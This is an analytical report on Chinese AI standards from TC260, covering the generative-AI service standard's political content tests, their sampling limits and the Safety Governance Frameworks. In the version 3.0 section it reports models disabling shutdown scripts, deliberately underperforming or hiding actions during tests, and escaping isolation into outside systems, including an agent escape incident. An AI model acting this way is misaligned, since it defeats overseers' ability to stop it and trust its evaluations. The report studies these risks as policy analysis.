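# Political content control and catastrophic-risk safety in Chinese AI standards

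## TC260, the word anquan, and how Chinese AI standards gain force

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes most of the country's AI safety standards. These standards cover political risks, and prohibit chatbots from producing content that challenges the ruling party or the socialist system. They also cover ordinary software and data faults, such as leaked personal information or unreliable answers in a medical service. Newer texts add catastrophic risks, including AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers protection against all of these risks, and TC260 treats them as parts of one subject.

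Chinese scientists and officials increasingly warn of catastrophic AI risk, and foreign governments have to judge whether they mean it. A reader who finds those warnings next to rules against political dissent may conclude that "safety" is mostly a name for regime protection (the use of rules to shield the party and the political system from challenge), or that the warnings and the rules have little to do with each other. European, American and British safety texts also contain value commitments (judgements about what is worth protecting and at what cost), and it is not obvious in advance how closely they resemble the Chinese ones.

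### Who runs TC260

TC260 is formally part of China's standards bureaucracy. The Standardization Administration of China approves all national technical committees. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员* explains that these committees each plan, draft and review standards in one field and have no legal personality of their own. *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, an entry in the database of the United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, dates the committee's founding under that older name to 15 April 2002.

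In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and what people may publish on it, has more influence over TC260. The agenda for the committee's plenary of 31 March 2026, published by SESEC (2026), a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, lists Wang Jingtao as both chairman of TC260 and deputy director of the CAC. Earlier, while Lu Wei headed the CAC, a CAC vice minister presided over the first meeting of the committee's second membership, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe TC260 as an organisation under the CAC, which leaves out the formal hierarchy but is probably right about who directs the committee.

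The people who take part in TC260 are a more mixed group. The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules* reported that the committee had grown from 48 to 81 members, mostly officials and people from domestic technology companies, and that Microsoft and Cisco were among the members of its working groups. In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group for AI, WG9. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes a lot of research on severe AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

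Drafting lists show the same range of organisations. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the service standard for generative AI, names about forty in its preface. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tsinghua and Peking universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information control, found that ten of the seventeen companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to this standard. Some of the same companies have therefore promised to take care over severe risks and helped to write the content rules. The lists don't show who makes the final decisions, though, and a company in a drafting group may have had very little influence over the political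 clauses.

### Four kinds of document

Chinese AI standards come in several legal forms. Companies must comply with mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB. Recommended national standards, which carry the prefix GB/T, are in principle voluntary. The service standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended standard and took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 also publishes technical documents and practice guides in its own name, which rank below the national standards. The committee's Safety Governance Frameworks survey AI risks and suggest countermeasures, and a new version has come out each September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox and stresses that it is not hard law.

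Chinese AI standards often begin as voluntary documents and gain force in later versions. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, trace this process in the rules on labelling AI-generated content. TC260 issued a voluntary guide in August 2023, and in September 2024 the CAC published a draft regulation together with a draft mandatory standard on labelling. According to Zou and Zhang, the voluntary stage lets regulators see what industry will adopt before they make it compulsory. The service standard also began as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in February 2024 and usually cited as TC260-003.

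Two more AI standards are on their way to becoming mandatory. One covers chatbots that imitate human companions. The CAC proposed the other, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), and China Mobile is leading its drafting. SESEC reports that some participants object that nobody has yet clearly defined an agent and that binding rules may come too early. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

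A document's formal rank is a poor guide to whether a company can ignore it. The CAC called version 2.0 of the framework a technical document of the committee in its announcement, as reproduced by Geopolitechs. TC260-003 carries the same label. Departing from the framework breaks no rule, but because of the filing process, a company that skipped the assessment in TC260-003 would have had trouble launching a chatbot at all.

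### The Interim Measures and filing

The central legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve, which includes prosperity, patriotism, and democracy and freedom as the party defines them. In AI rules, the phrase serves mainly as a heading for forbidden content: incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Most governments restrict some of these, but they don't usually ban harm to the national image or false information that the law leaves undefined.

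Article 4's other four items cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of other people, and accuracy and reliability. The service standard uses all five items, in the same order, as the headings for its list of 31 risks, against which providers test their models. The political heading comes first because the political item comes first in the regulation. Article 4 has no item on weapons knowledge or loss of control.

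Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Under Article 21, providers that break the Measures face penalties under existing laws. If those laws don't cover the violation, the regulator can issue warnings and orders to correct, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

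The Measures give little detail on what the assessment should contain, and the standards supply it. TC260-003 instructed providers who file to run the tests in its ninth chapter and submit the report. The introduction to GB/T 45654 presents that standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation. GB/T 45654 is legally classed as "recommended", but the label is rather misleading about how much choice a company has. Zou and Zhang call TC260-003 mandatory, which is formally wrong but describes the position of a company that wants to launch.

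Sources disagree about how hard the process is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* distinguishes the older registration of algorithms, largely a formality, from the filing of generative models, in which the authorities test the model directly over several rounds. The article also contrasts two scholars' accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. The two accounts may each be right about different companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 services on the CAC's register at the end of 2024 and, separately, 105 applications that use an already registered model and had registered only with local offices. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026),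 a vendor whose figures need checking against the CAC's own lists, gives 796 and 481 for the end of February 2026.

Enforcement of the stricter provisions is even less certain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the service standard, doubts in its introduction that regulators can enforce them in a market with such fierce competition and rapid releases.

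This system grew out of online content control. Provisions issued in November 2018 by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security already used the public opinion and social mobilization trigger, requiring security assessments of internet services with those properties. The 2020 rules on the "online information content ecosystem" set separate duties for content producers, platforms and users. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, introduced in 2021, kept the 2018 trigger and tied a new algorithm filing system to it, and a regulation on synthetic media followed in 2022. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the safety evaluations under these two regulations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. In 2023 regulators brought generative AI into the same system and, under Article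 9, made the provider responsible for what its model writes as the producer of that content. According to Zou and Zhang, this was the first time Chinese rules had put an AI provider in this position.

Because of this descent, the filing duty depends on a service's reach over the public, whatever its model can do. The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A modest chatbot with a large audience therefore has to file, while a far more capable model that stays inside a laboratory does not. This threshold is sensible for controlling public opinion, but strange for catastrophic risks such as a model helping to make a pathogen or slipping out of its developers' control.

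### The meaning of anquan

English separates safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about attacks and threats. *Anquan* covers both, so a translator has to choose. In a note to its translation of the service standard, CSET explains that it mostly chose "safety" because the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The drafters' own English title for the standard uses "security", but TC260 uses "safety" in the official English name of its other main text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

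Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the political part very well. When a chatbot accurately describes a banned subject, there has been no accident and no attack. The rules here require content security, which means keeping forbidden information out of a service's output. This makes sense as a kind of *anquan* only in light of Chinese national security doctrine. Xi Jinping set out the current doctrine in 2014, and Article 3 of the National Security Law of 2015 makes political security its foundation. Political security roughly means the security of party rule and the socialist system. An official trained in this doctrine would see incitement against the state as close to the central case of a threat to *anquan*, and could in good faith include it in a list of AI risks.

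A foreign reader needs context to tell what a Chinese author means by *anquan*. Sheehan gives the example of a July 2024 call by the party's Central Committee for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while the content of generative AI comes up briefly in another section. He concludes with some confidence that the clause is about large-scale threats to the public and has nothing to do with censorship. China Media Project reads the 2025 standards the opposite way, as a scheme that puts the regime's political security first. The two readings don't contradict each other, because they concern different texts. But a claim about what "China" means by AI safety is of little use unless the reader knows which document it is based on.

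### Three senses of mixing

Content control and severe-risk safety can share an institution, a document or a test. Critics and defenders of the Chinese texts tend to treat these three kinds of overlap as the same, although the evidence for each is different.

TC260 writes the rules for both political content control and catastrophic-risk safety, so the two share an institution. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's own data and technology support centre among the drafters of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. A shared institution can still produce texts that have little to do with politics. The main provisions of the planned agent standard, as SESEC lists them, cover permissions, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown.

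A single text can cover both political content control and catastrophic-risk safety. The 2026 framework, in a single sentence of principle, promises timely action against risks to citizens' lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. Readers can usefully ask whether such a text is separable, meaning that someone could read, adopt and check the part on catastrophic risk without taking on the political part.

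Political content control and catastrophic-risk safety share a test when a model passes or fails on a single score that combines, say, political answers with answers about weapons. This would be the most troublesome kind of sharing for an outsider, who could not tell from a pass which of the two the developer had worked on. The score in the service standard combines political content with discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but the list behind it has no separate entry for weapons knowledge or loss of control. TC260-003 came a little closer to covering those risks. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, it told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no further detail on these risks, and the national standard later dropped the passage.

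## What the generative AI service standard requires and measures

GB/T 45654-2025 turns the five headings of the Interim Measures into tests that a company can run. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued it on 25 April 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that must be filed because they can influence public opinion. Three chapters set requirements for the training data, the model and how the service is run. Appendix A lists the 31 risks, and Appendix B describes how to assess a service against each requirement.

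A provider has to use the list of 31 risks to meet clause 5.2, which is in the main body of the Chinese original, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The clause requires a qualified rate of at least 90 percent, and a note defines that rate as the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. The standard labels both appendices "informative", which in standards drafting normally marks material that nobody has to follow, but the label has little effect on the list of risks.

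### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups. The eight risks under core socialist values follow the forbidden content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, and the last covers anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. Nine concern discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other grounds. The five commercial risks are infringement of intellectual property, breaches of business ethics, leaks of trade secrets, unfair competition and other commercial violations. Seven concern the rights of other people, such as their health, reputation, privacy and personal information.

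The last two risks apply only to services in fields with higher safety needs, such as critical infrastructure, medical information, psychological counselling or finance. In these fields, an output also fails if it seriously contradicts scientific common knowledge or mainstream understanding, or if it contains no serious error but does not help the user.

How political this list looks depends on which items one counts as political. In introducing its translation of SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), CSET writes that the text primarily aims to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples include pornography, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, as well as criticism of the party's monopoly on power. That description is rather loose, since governments of every kind object to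 defamation and copyright infringement. Only three of the 31 items directly protect the state: those on subversion, on national security and the national image, and on separatism. "False and harmful information" could easily count as a fourth.

The minimum amounts of test material in Appendix B are a better guide to the drafters' priorities.

| Group | Risks | Test questions per risk | Test questions for the group | Keywords per risk |
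|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | no minimum |
| Rights of other people | 7 | 20 | 140 | no minimum |
| Services with higher safety needs | 2 | 20 | 40 | no minimum |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | |

Political and moral content gets the most attention on both measures, but a provider has to write as many questions about age discrimination as about subversion.

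A few items fit poorly into a test of outputs. For example, one of the commercial risks is the use of algorithms, data or platforms to build a monopoly. This is something a company does, and it would be hard to detect in a sampled answer. The drafters seem to have carried the item over from the Interim Measures without considering how to test for it.

The list leaves out weapons knowledge, loss of control, cyberattacks and deception by a model. A tester might still fail an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent by placing it under terrorism, national security, harm to health or the catch-all for illegal content, but no clause requires a provider to ask the model how to make one. Loss of control is even harder to place, because almost all the items describe faults in content, and a system could resist being shut down without producing any forbidden content.

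### Limits on training data

A provider must check every source of training data twice. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting anything, the provider samples the source at random, and it may not collect from that source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". After collection it samples again, and it may not train on the data if the share is above 5 percent. "Illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. The two risks for services with higher safety needs don't count here.

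The ceiling applies to whole sources. If more than 5% of the articles on a Taiwanese news site count as undermining national unity, the provider must exclude the entire domain, including articles on unrelated subjects such as sports. The standard allows foreign data but tells providers to combine it "reasonably" with domestic sources. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

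Providers must still filter all data from acceptable sources, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories), human checks or similar methods. For each type of data, Appendix B expects at least 96 percent of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items to be free of the listed risks, and at least 98 percent when software checks a tenth of the total. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2 percent would be 20 million, so a model trained in full compliance may still have learned a good deal that it is not supposed to repeat.

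### The question banks

For the assessment, a provider prepares a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and updates it at least once a week. The library needs to cover only the first two groups of risks. The provider also writes at least 2,000 test questions and revises them at least once a month. The questions must cover all 31 risks and every language and type of output the service offers.

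Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when a model refuses. Clause 5.2 requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The must-refuse bank contains at least 20 questions for each of the 17 risks under core socialist values and discrimination. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from this bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

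The must-answer bank, by contrast, tests whether the model refuses too many questions. It must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying in its service), as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of at least 300 questions.

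The must-answer bank rules out the easiest way to comply, which would be to have a model decline every question that touched on Chinese politics. A compliant model has to discuss the political system and the country's history without harming the national image or spreading whatever counts as false and harmful information. This is a stronger form of content control than silence, because it pushes developers towards a model that gives acceptable answers.

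CSET's introduction to its translation of TC260-003, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of February 2024, mentions guidelines on how to answer questions about the political system and history, but the standard contains no sample answers. It specifies which subjects a model must answer questions about and what its answers must not contain, and the company has to work out the rest.

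Specialised models are an exception. The provider of a mathematics tutor, for example, may leave history out of the must-answer bank but then has to include history questions in the must-refuse bank. A narrow service can therefore avoid political subjects altogether if it does so consistently.

### What a model needs to pass

Clause B.2.2.2 requires assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank of test questions and have people judge the model's answers. Assessors also use keywords, classifiers or other software to check answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. The qualified rate must reach 90 percent in both checks. TC260-003 treated keywords and classifiers as separate tests, each with a 90 percent threshold.

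All failures count the same. A model that produces 1,000 outputs passes with 100 failures, whether they are clumsy remarks about older workers or calls to overthrow the state.

The minimum quotas account for 1,130 questions, with 850 on the first two groups and 280 on the other 14 risks. In a bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, the provider chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. At least 20 percent of such a bank must cover core socialist values, and the share could reach 63.5 percent if the provider used all 870 for that subject. Two companies could therefore report the same qualified rate on very different tests.

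If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the required 50 on incitement to subversion, a draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed every one and got everything else right would score about 97.5 percent. The must-refuse test is stricter, but this model could pass it too. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern subversion, a draw of 300 will include about 12, and the rule allows 15 wrong answers.

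A standard that lists political risks first can let such a model through partly because it measures raw output, before any filtering. The provider must also screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the national standard lets the provider choose the number. The provider also needs monitoring staff who keep up with national policy, and a model that runs on a user's own device must come with keyword screening on the device. During filing, the authorities may test the model themselves. A good part of a Chinese chatbot's political strictness may therefore come from controls that the qualified rate does not measure.

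A high rate can also result from tuning the model to the test questions. Clause 5.1 suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model, and test again. This is sensible, but no clause stops a provider from using the same questions for the assessment. The result would then mostly show how well the model had learned them.

### Common faults and rare ones

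A pass rate is a reasonable measure for ordinary content faults because they are frequent enough to show up in a sample and a single one usually does limited harm. For example, 1,000 answers are enough to estimate how often a chatbot insults people. If each question were an independent draw from a large pool, a model with a true qualified rate of 92 percent would pass about 99 times in 100, and one with a true rate of 88 percent would pass about 3 times in 100.

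Sampling works much less well for rare faults. If a model gives usable help with a weapon in one of every 10,000 answers to relevant questions, a sample of 1,000 such answers would contain no example about nine times in ten. Even zero failures in 1,000 independent trials would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, which allows for up to 3,000 failures in a million comparable questions. To support a claim of less than one in a million, assessors would need roughly three million answers without a failure.

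A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the threshold itself allows for failures. If the sample did include the weapons answer, it would count as one of the 100 that the model may get wrong. A 90 percent threshold makes sense only if it matters little which tenth of the answers are wrong, and it plainly matters if one of them helps someone with a pathogen.

Random sampling also differs from the behavior of a malicious user, who will rephrase a request for dangerous instructions many times and keep whichever version works. The average result on a fixed question bank is a poor guide to the worst answer such a user could get. Testing against a catastrophic-risk line requires testers who try hard to get that answer and a rule under which one success may be enough to fail the model.

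The qualified rate can still be a reasonable measure of what the drafters chose to measure. When a Chinese company reports 96 percent, outsiders learn something about insults, obscenity and political content taken together, but almost nothing about severe risks. The same would be true of any country's content test built this way. Adding a 32nd risk called "weapons knowledge" would change little, because its 20 questions would be averaged with all the others.

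### How the long-term risks came and went

The standard went through four public versions, and only one mentions severe risks. TC260 published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023. Its general provisions link the document to filing and remind providers of their other duties on cybersecurity, data and personal information, but do not mention long-term risk.

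TC260-003, the final version of February 2024, added a sentence on deception, self-replication, self-modification, malware and weapons to the same chapter. This was a notable addition to a document concerned mainly with content. The drafters worded it as a requirement ("shall") rather than a recommendation.

The sentence was in chapter 4, however, and the safety assessment under TC260-003 covered only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore complete the whole assessment and report that it fully met the requirements without mentioning self-replication or weapons.

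By 17 May 2024, less than three months later, the sentence was gone. SAMR's draft of the national standard replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection. The published versions contain no explanation for the change. TC260 may have intended to deal with such risks in its Safety Governance Frameworks, the first of which followed in September 2024, or it may have cared less about them than the February text suggested.

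Another plausible explanation, given the other changes, is that the drafters were cutting general statements that nobody could test. The May 2024 draft also dropped the instruction to guide models towards "positive" content and the separate ban on training with information that Chinese law blocks. The final standard dropped a clause on the supply chain for chips and software, which had been added in February 2024 and kept in the May draft. Because the drafters cut political and strategic clauses too, it is hard to read the removal of the severe-risk clause as a judgment about catastrophic risk in particular.

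The final version also made many additions, including regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), rules for models on users' devices and step-by-step assessment methods. The 90 percent rate moved from an informative appendix in the May draft to the main body. The drafters thus strengthened the content test in the same revision that left out severe risks, though they could have written a test for those risks too.

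### The drafters

The China Electronics Standardization Institute is first in the list of drafting organisations. The police institute on the list, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, also helped draft the earlier TC260-003. Some AI developers helped draft only one of the two texts. DeepSeek, 01.AI and ModelBest are only on the later list, and Baichuan AI, SenseTime and Zhipu AI are only on the earlier one. Because so many developers changed, a company's absence from the list is weak evidence of its views on the content rules.

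SAMR's Chinese text lists Yang Min (杨珉) and Pan Xudong (潘旭东) among the standard's individual drafters. Researchers with those names at Fudan University co-wrote a 2024 study of self-replication in AI systems. They may well be the same people, since Fudan is one of the drafting organisations, but the list gives no affiliations and the match is unconfirmed. Yang Min's name also appears on TC260-003, the version with the sentence on self-replication, but Pan Xudong's does not.

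If they are the same people, the group that wrote the standard included experts on self-replication, a risk for which the standard has no item. The omission would then more likely reflect a decision about what a standard for public chatbots should cover than ignorance of the risk. The list does not show whether either researcher argued for a different decision.

### The training-data standard and the emergency guide

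A companion standard, GB/T 45652, applies the same approach to training data. The April 2024 draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires providers to record where each piece of data came from. They must record the address for a website, and the name of the service and the user's identification number for material typed in by a user. Providers then use keywords, classifiers and human sampling to find and filter out 29 categories of risky content, which fall under the same four headings as the first 29 risks in the service standard.

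The draft also covers data leaks, theft and poisoning (the planting of harmful material in training data), which are not specifically political. A provider that had built a filter for such material could probably also use it to remove detailed instructions for making pathogens, but the draft has no category for them.

In September 2025 TC260 added a guide to handling emergencies at generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), it divides the work into preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and later review. Providers are to maintain keyword libraries, defend against network attacks, and immediately report incidents of Level 3 and above. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide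 covers ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and that severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and on business losses.

Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) mentions only content control in its headline, although the article notes that the guide addresses a range of risks. Forbidden content and cyberattacks go through the same reporting procedure in the guide, as they would in any document built around *anquan*. The guide's form is more promising for severe risks than the service standard's, because a duty to report applies to a single event, however good the service's average is. Neither summary of the guide mentions weapons misuse or loss of control, but MLex names only three of the ten categories.

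### What the texts leave open about enforcement

TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 are rather vague about what happens to a provider that falls short. Under TC260-003, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside body. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign a self-assessment. If the service missed a requirement, the report had to explain why, and the overall finding became "partially met". No clause states that this finding blocks a filing. Under GB/T 45654, each item is rated compliant or non-compliant, with no rule for combining the results.

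CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) criticises a recent decline in openness. TC260 put the service standard online two months after it was issued. By December 2025, CSET had found no public full text of the final training-data standard or a related data-labelling standard, although both dated from April. Companies in the drafting groups presumably knew what the final standards contained, but outsiders had only the drafts.

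A foreign reader therefore can't tell from the figures in Appendix B how strictly regulators treat a model that scores 89 percent, whether they accept a company's own questions, or whether they treat a political failure more harshly than the equal weighting suggests. Records of refused filings, repeat tests and penalties would help answer these questions. The standard requires providers to tell the public about their services' limitations and intended uses, but not to publish their assessment results.

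## How the three Safety Governance Frameworks place catastrophic risk beside ideology

TC260's Safety Governance Frameworks cover the severe risks missing from the service standard. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each version contains principles, a risk classification, technical countermeasures, governance measures for authorities and industry, and guidelines for people who build or use AI. All three include political content and catastrophic risk, but later versions put the catastrophic risks under different headings.

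The frameworks don't bind companies. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls version 3.0 a yardstick regulators can use to judge a company's conduct, and says companies that follow it voluntarily may win customers' trust. Geopolitechs describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while it holds back from new binding rules. A risk's place in the frameworks is therefore a fair early sign of what TC260 may later turn into a standard, but it is only weak evidence of what companies do about that risk today.

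### Version 1.0: loss of control as an ethical risk

Version 1.0 separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. TC260's English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists the main political and catastrophic risks under five different headings.

| Item in version 1.0 | Heading | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign export restrictions that cut off chips, software and tools | Risks from AI systems | Inherent |
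| Generated content that threatens ideological security | Cyberspace risks | Application |
| Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Real-world risks | Application |
| Cognitive warfare | Cognitive risks | Application |
| AI that tries to seize control from humans | Ethical risks | Application |

The item on loss of control is a single sentence at the end of the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. It describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

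The heading a risk falls under matters because the framework assigns countermeasures by heading. It lists two technical measures for ethical risks: developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. Filtering out discrimination would do nothing about a system that seeks power. Emergency controls might help if operators noticed the problem in time and the system responded to the controls.

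TC260 gave more thought to weapons, out of concern that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, acquire and use them. Under Version 1.0, developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material and get better at tracing how their systems are ultimately used. A company could do both, but the text includes no way to check that it has. The draft standard on training data, published five months earlier, had no category for such material.

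The political items are just as brief. In party usage, "ideological security" means protecting the official ideology against rival ideas. The term appears beside national security and citizens' lives and property in a list of things that false, biased or infringing content can endanger. Cognitive warfare means using fabricated media and automated accounts to change how a population thinks. Version 1.0 describes it partly as interference in the affairs of other countries, a concern many governments share. An equivalent of ideological security is much harder to find in a country where no party has an official ideology to protect.

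Version 1.0 does not use "safety" mainly to mean censorship, but its single sentence on AI seizing control is weak evidence that its drafters had a plan for that risk.

### Version 2.0: weapons knowledge and human survival

Version 2.0 keeps its predecessor's structure. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* attributes most of the changes to a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The classification gained a third category, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and humanity. Loss of control moved into this category, which also covers risks to employment and the social order.

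In 2025, TC260 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, which applies to the whole document. In the 2024 version, loss of control was the last item under one heading in the risk list.

The item on weapons became more specific about how the harm would occur. Training data contains basic theory about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A model that can also look up documents while it answers might combine this theory with what it finds, and extremists or terrorists could use the answers to learn how to design and make such weapons. Existing controls on the knowledge would then fail.

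The Chinese text uses *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control", both for dangerous knowledge that the authorities can no longer contain and for machines that their operators can no longer control. Counting how often the term appears in the frameworks would therefore exaggerate the attention they give to AI systems that resist people.

Sources describe the authorship of version 2.0 differently. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, and finds growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control alongside the party's older focus on information content. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says the Chinese government drafted version 2.0 with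 research organisations and leading companies. Both descriptions fit a committee working under the CAC's guidance. But a foreign government that wants to know whether Beijing has committed itself to anything should probably go by the first, since experts can list a risk without any ministry agreeing to act on it.

A Chinese researcher whom China Daily identifies as Wang said that the new category goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to include social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. He described the ultimate purpose as keeping the country secure, society stable and the human species alive. He seems to regard human survival as the largest thing that *anquan* protects, and the stability of Chinese society as a smaller thing of the same kind.

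### Version 3.0: models that deceive their evaluators

By September 2026, TC260 could cite incidents. The preface to version 3.0 describes a shift in AI from answering questions to carrying out tasks. This shift led to the most important change in the severe-risk clauses, which now list deliberate misbehavior by models under "Model safety risks", the first heading in the classification, together with invented facts and weak safeguards.

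Clause 2.1.1(d) covers models that break rules in order to finish a task. Such a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get around its safeguards. It may also deceive the people who evaluate it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the clause gives three examples from industry reports:

- A model that received an instruction to shut down carried on with its task by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
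- A model that recognised a test environment deliberately performed worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model that wanted a better test score exploited flaws in its environment, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems.

The framework names no companies, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Reuters story *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in The Standard, mentions that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to analyse the attack.

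In version 1.0 the problem was a future self-aware AI. Version 3.0 describes faults that testers have already seen, and the clause does not involve self-awareness. The box also states that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its evaluation harder to trust. This is a problem for TC260's own service standard, in which a model passes by answering questions from a bank. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a high qualified rate is less reassuring, including for political answers.

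Cyberattack has its own heading, 2.2.3. The clauses there cover people who use AI to attack, defences that can't keep up, and an agent that decides by itself to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal, and then does so. According to the framework, in a serious case such an agent could cause a large cyber incident with no warning.

The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. This passage assigns no one a task. The opening paragraph of the principles includes a commitment to "actively study" common criteria for catastrophic risk. The same paragraph makes innovation and development the first priority and preventing risk the "starting point". The two phrases carry nearly equal weight in official Chinese, so the paragraph should not be read as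 putting safety second. A regulator who wanted to halt a promising project would therefore find support in the principles both for halting it and for letting it continue.

Clause 2.1.1(b) goes against a Chinese commercial interest. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, and the clause states that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. Its criticism of closed models is at least as strong: their makers set the rules alone and let outsiders inspect little. This criticism is accurate enough, though it also suits China in its rivalry with American companies.

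### Ideology, sovereignty and export controls in version 3.0

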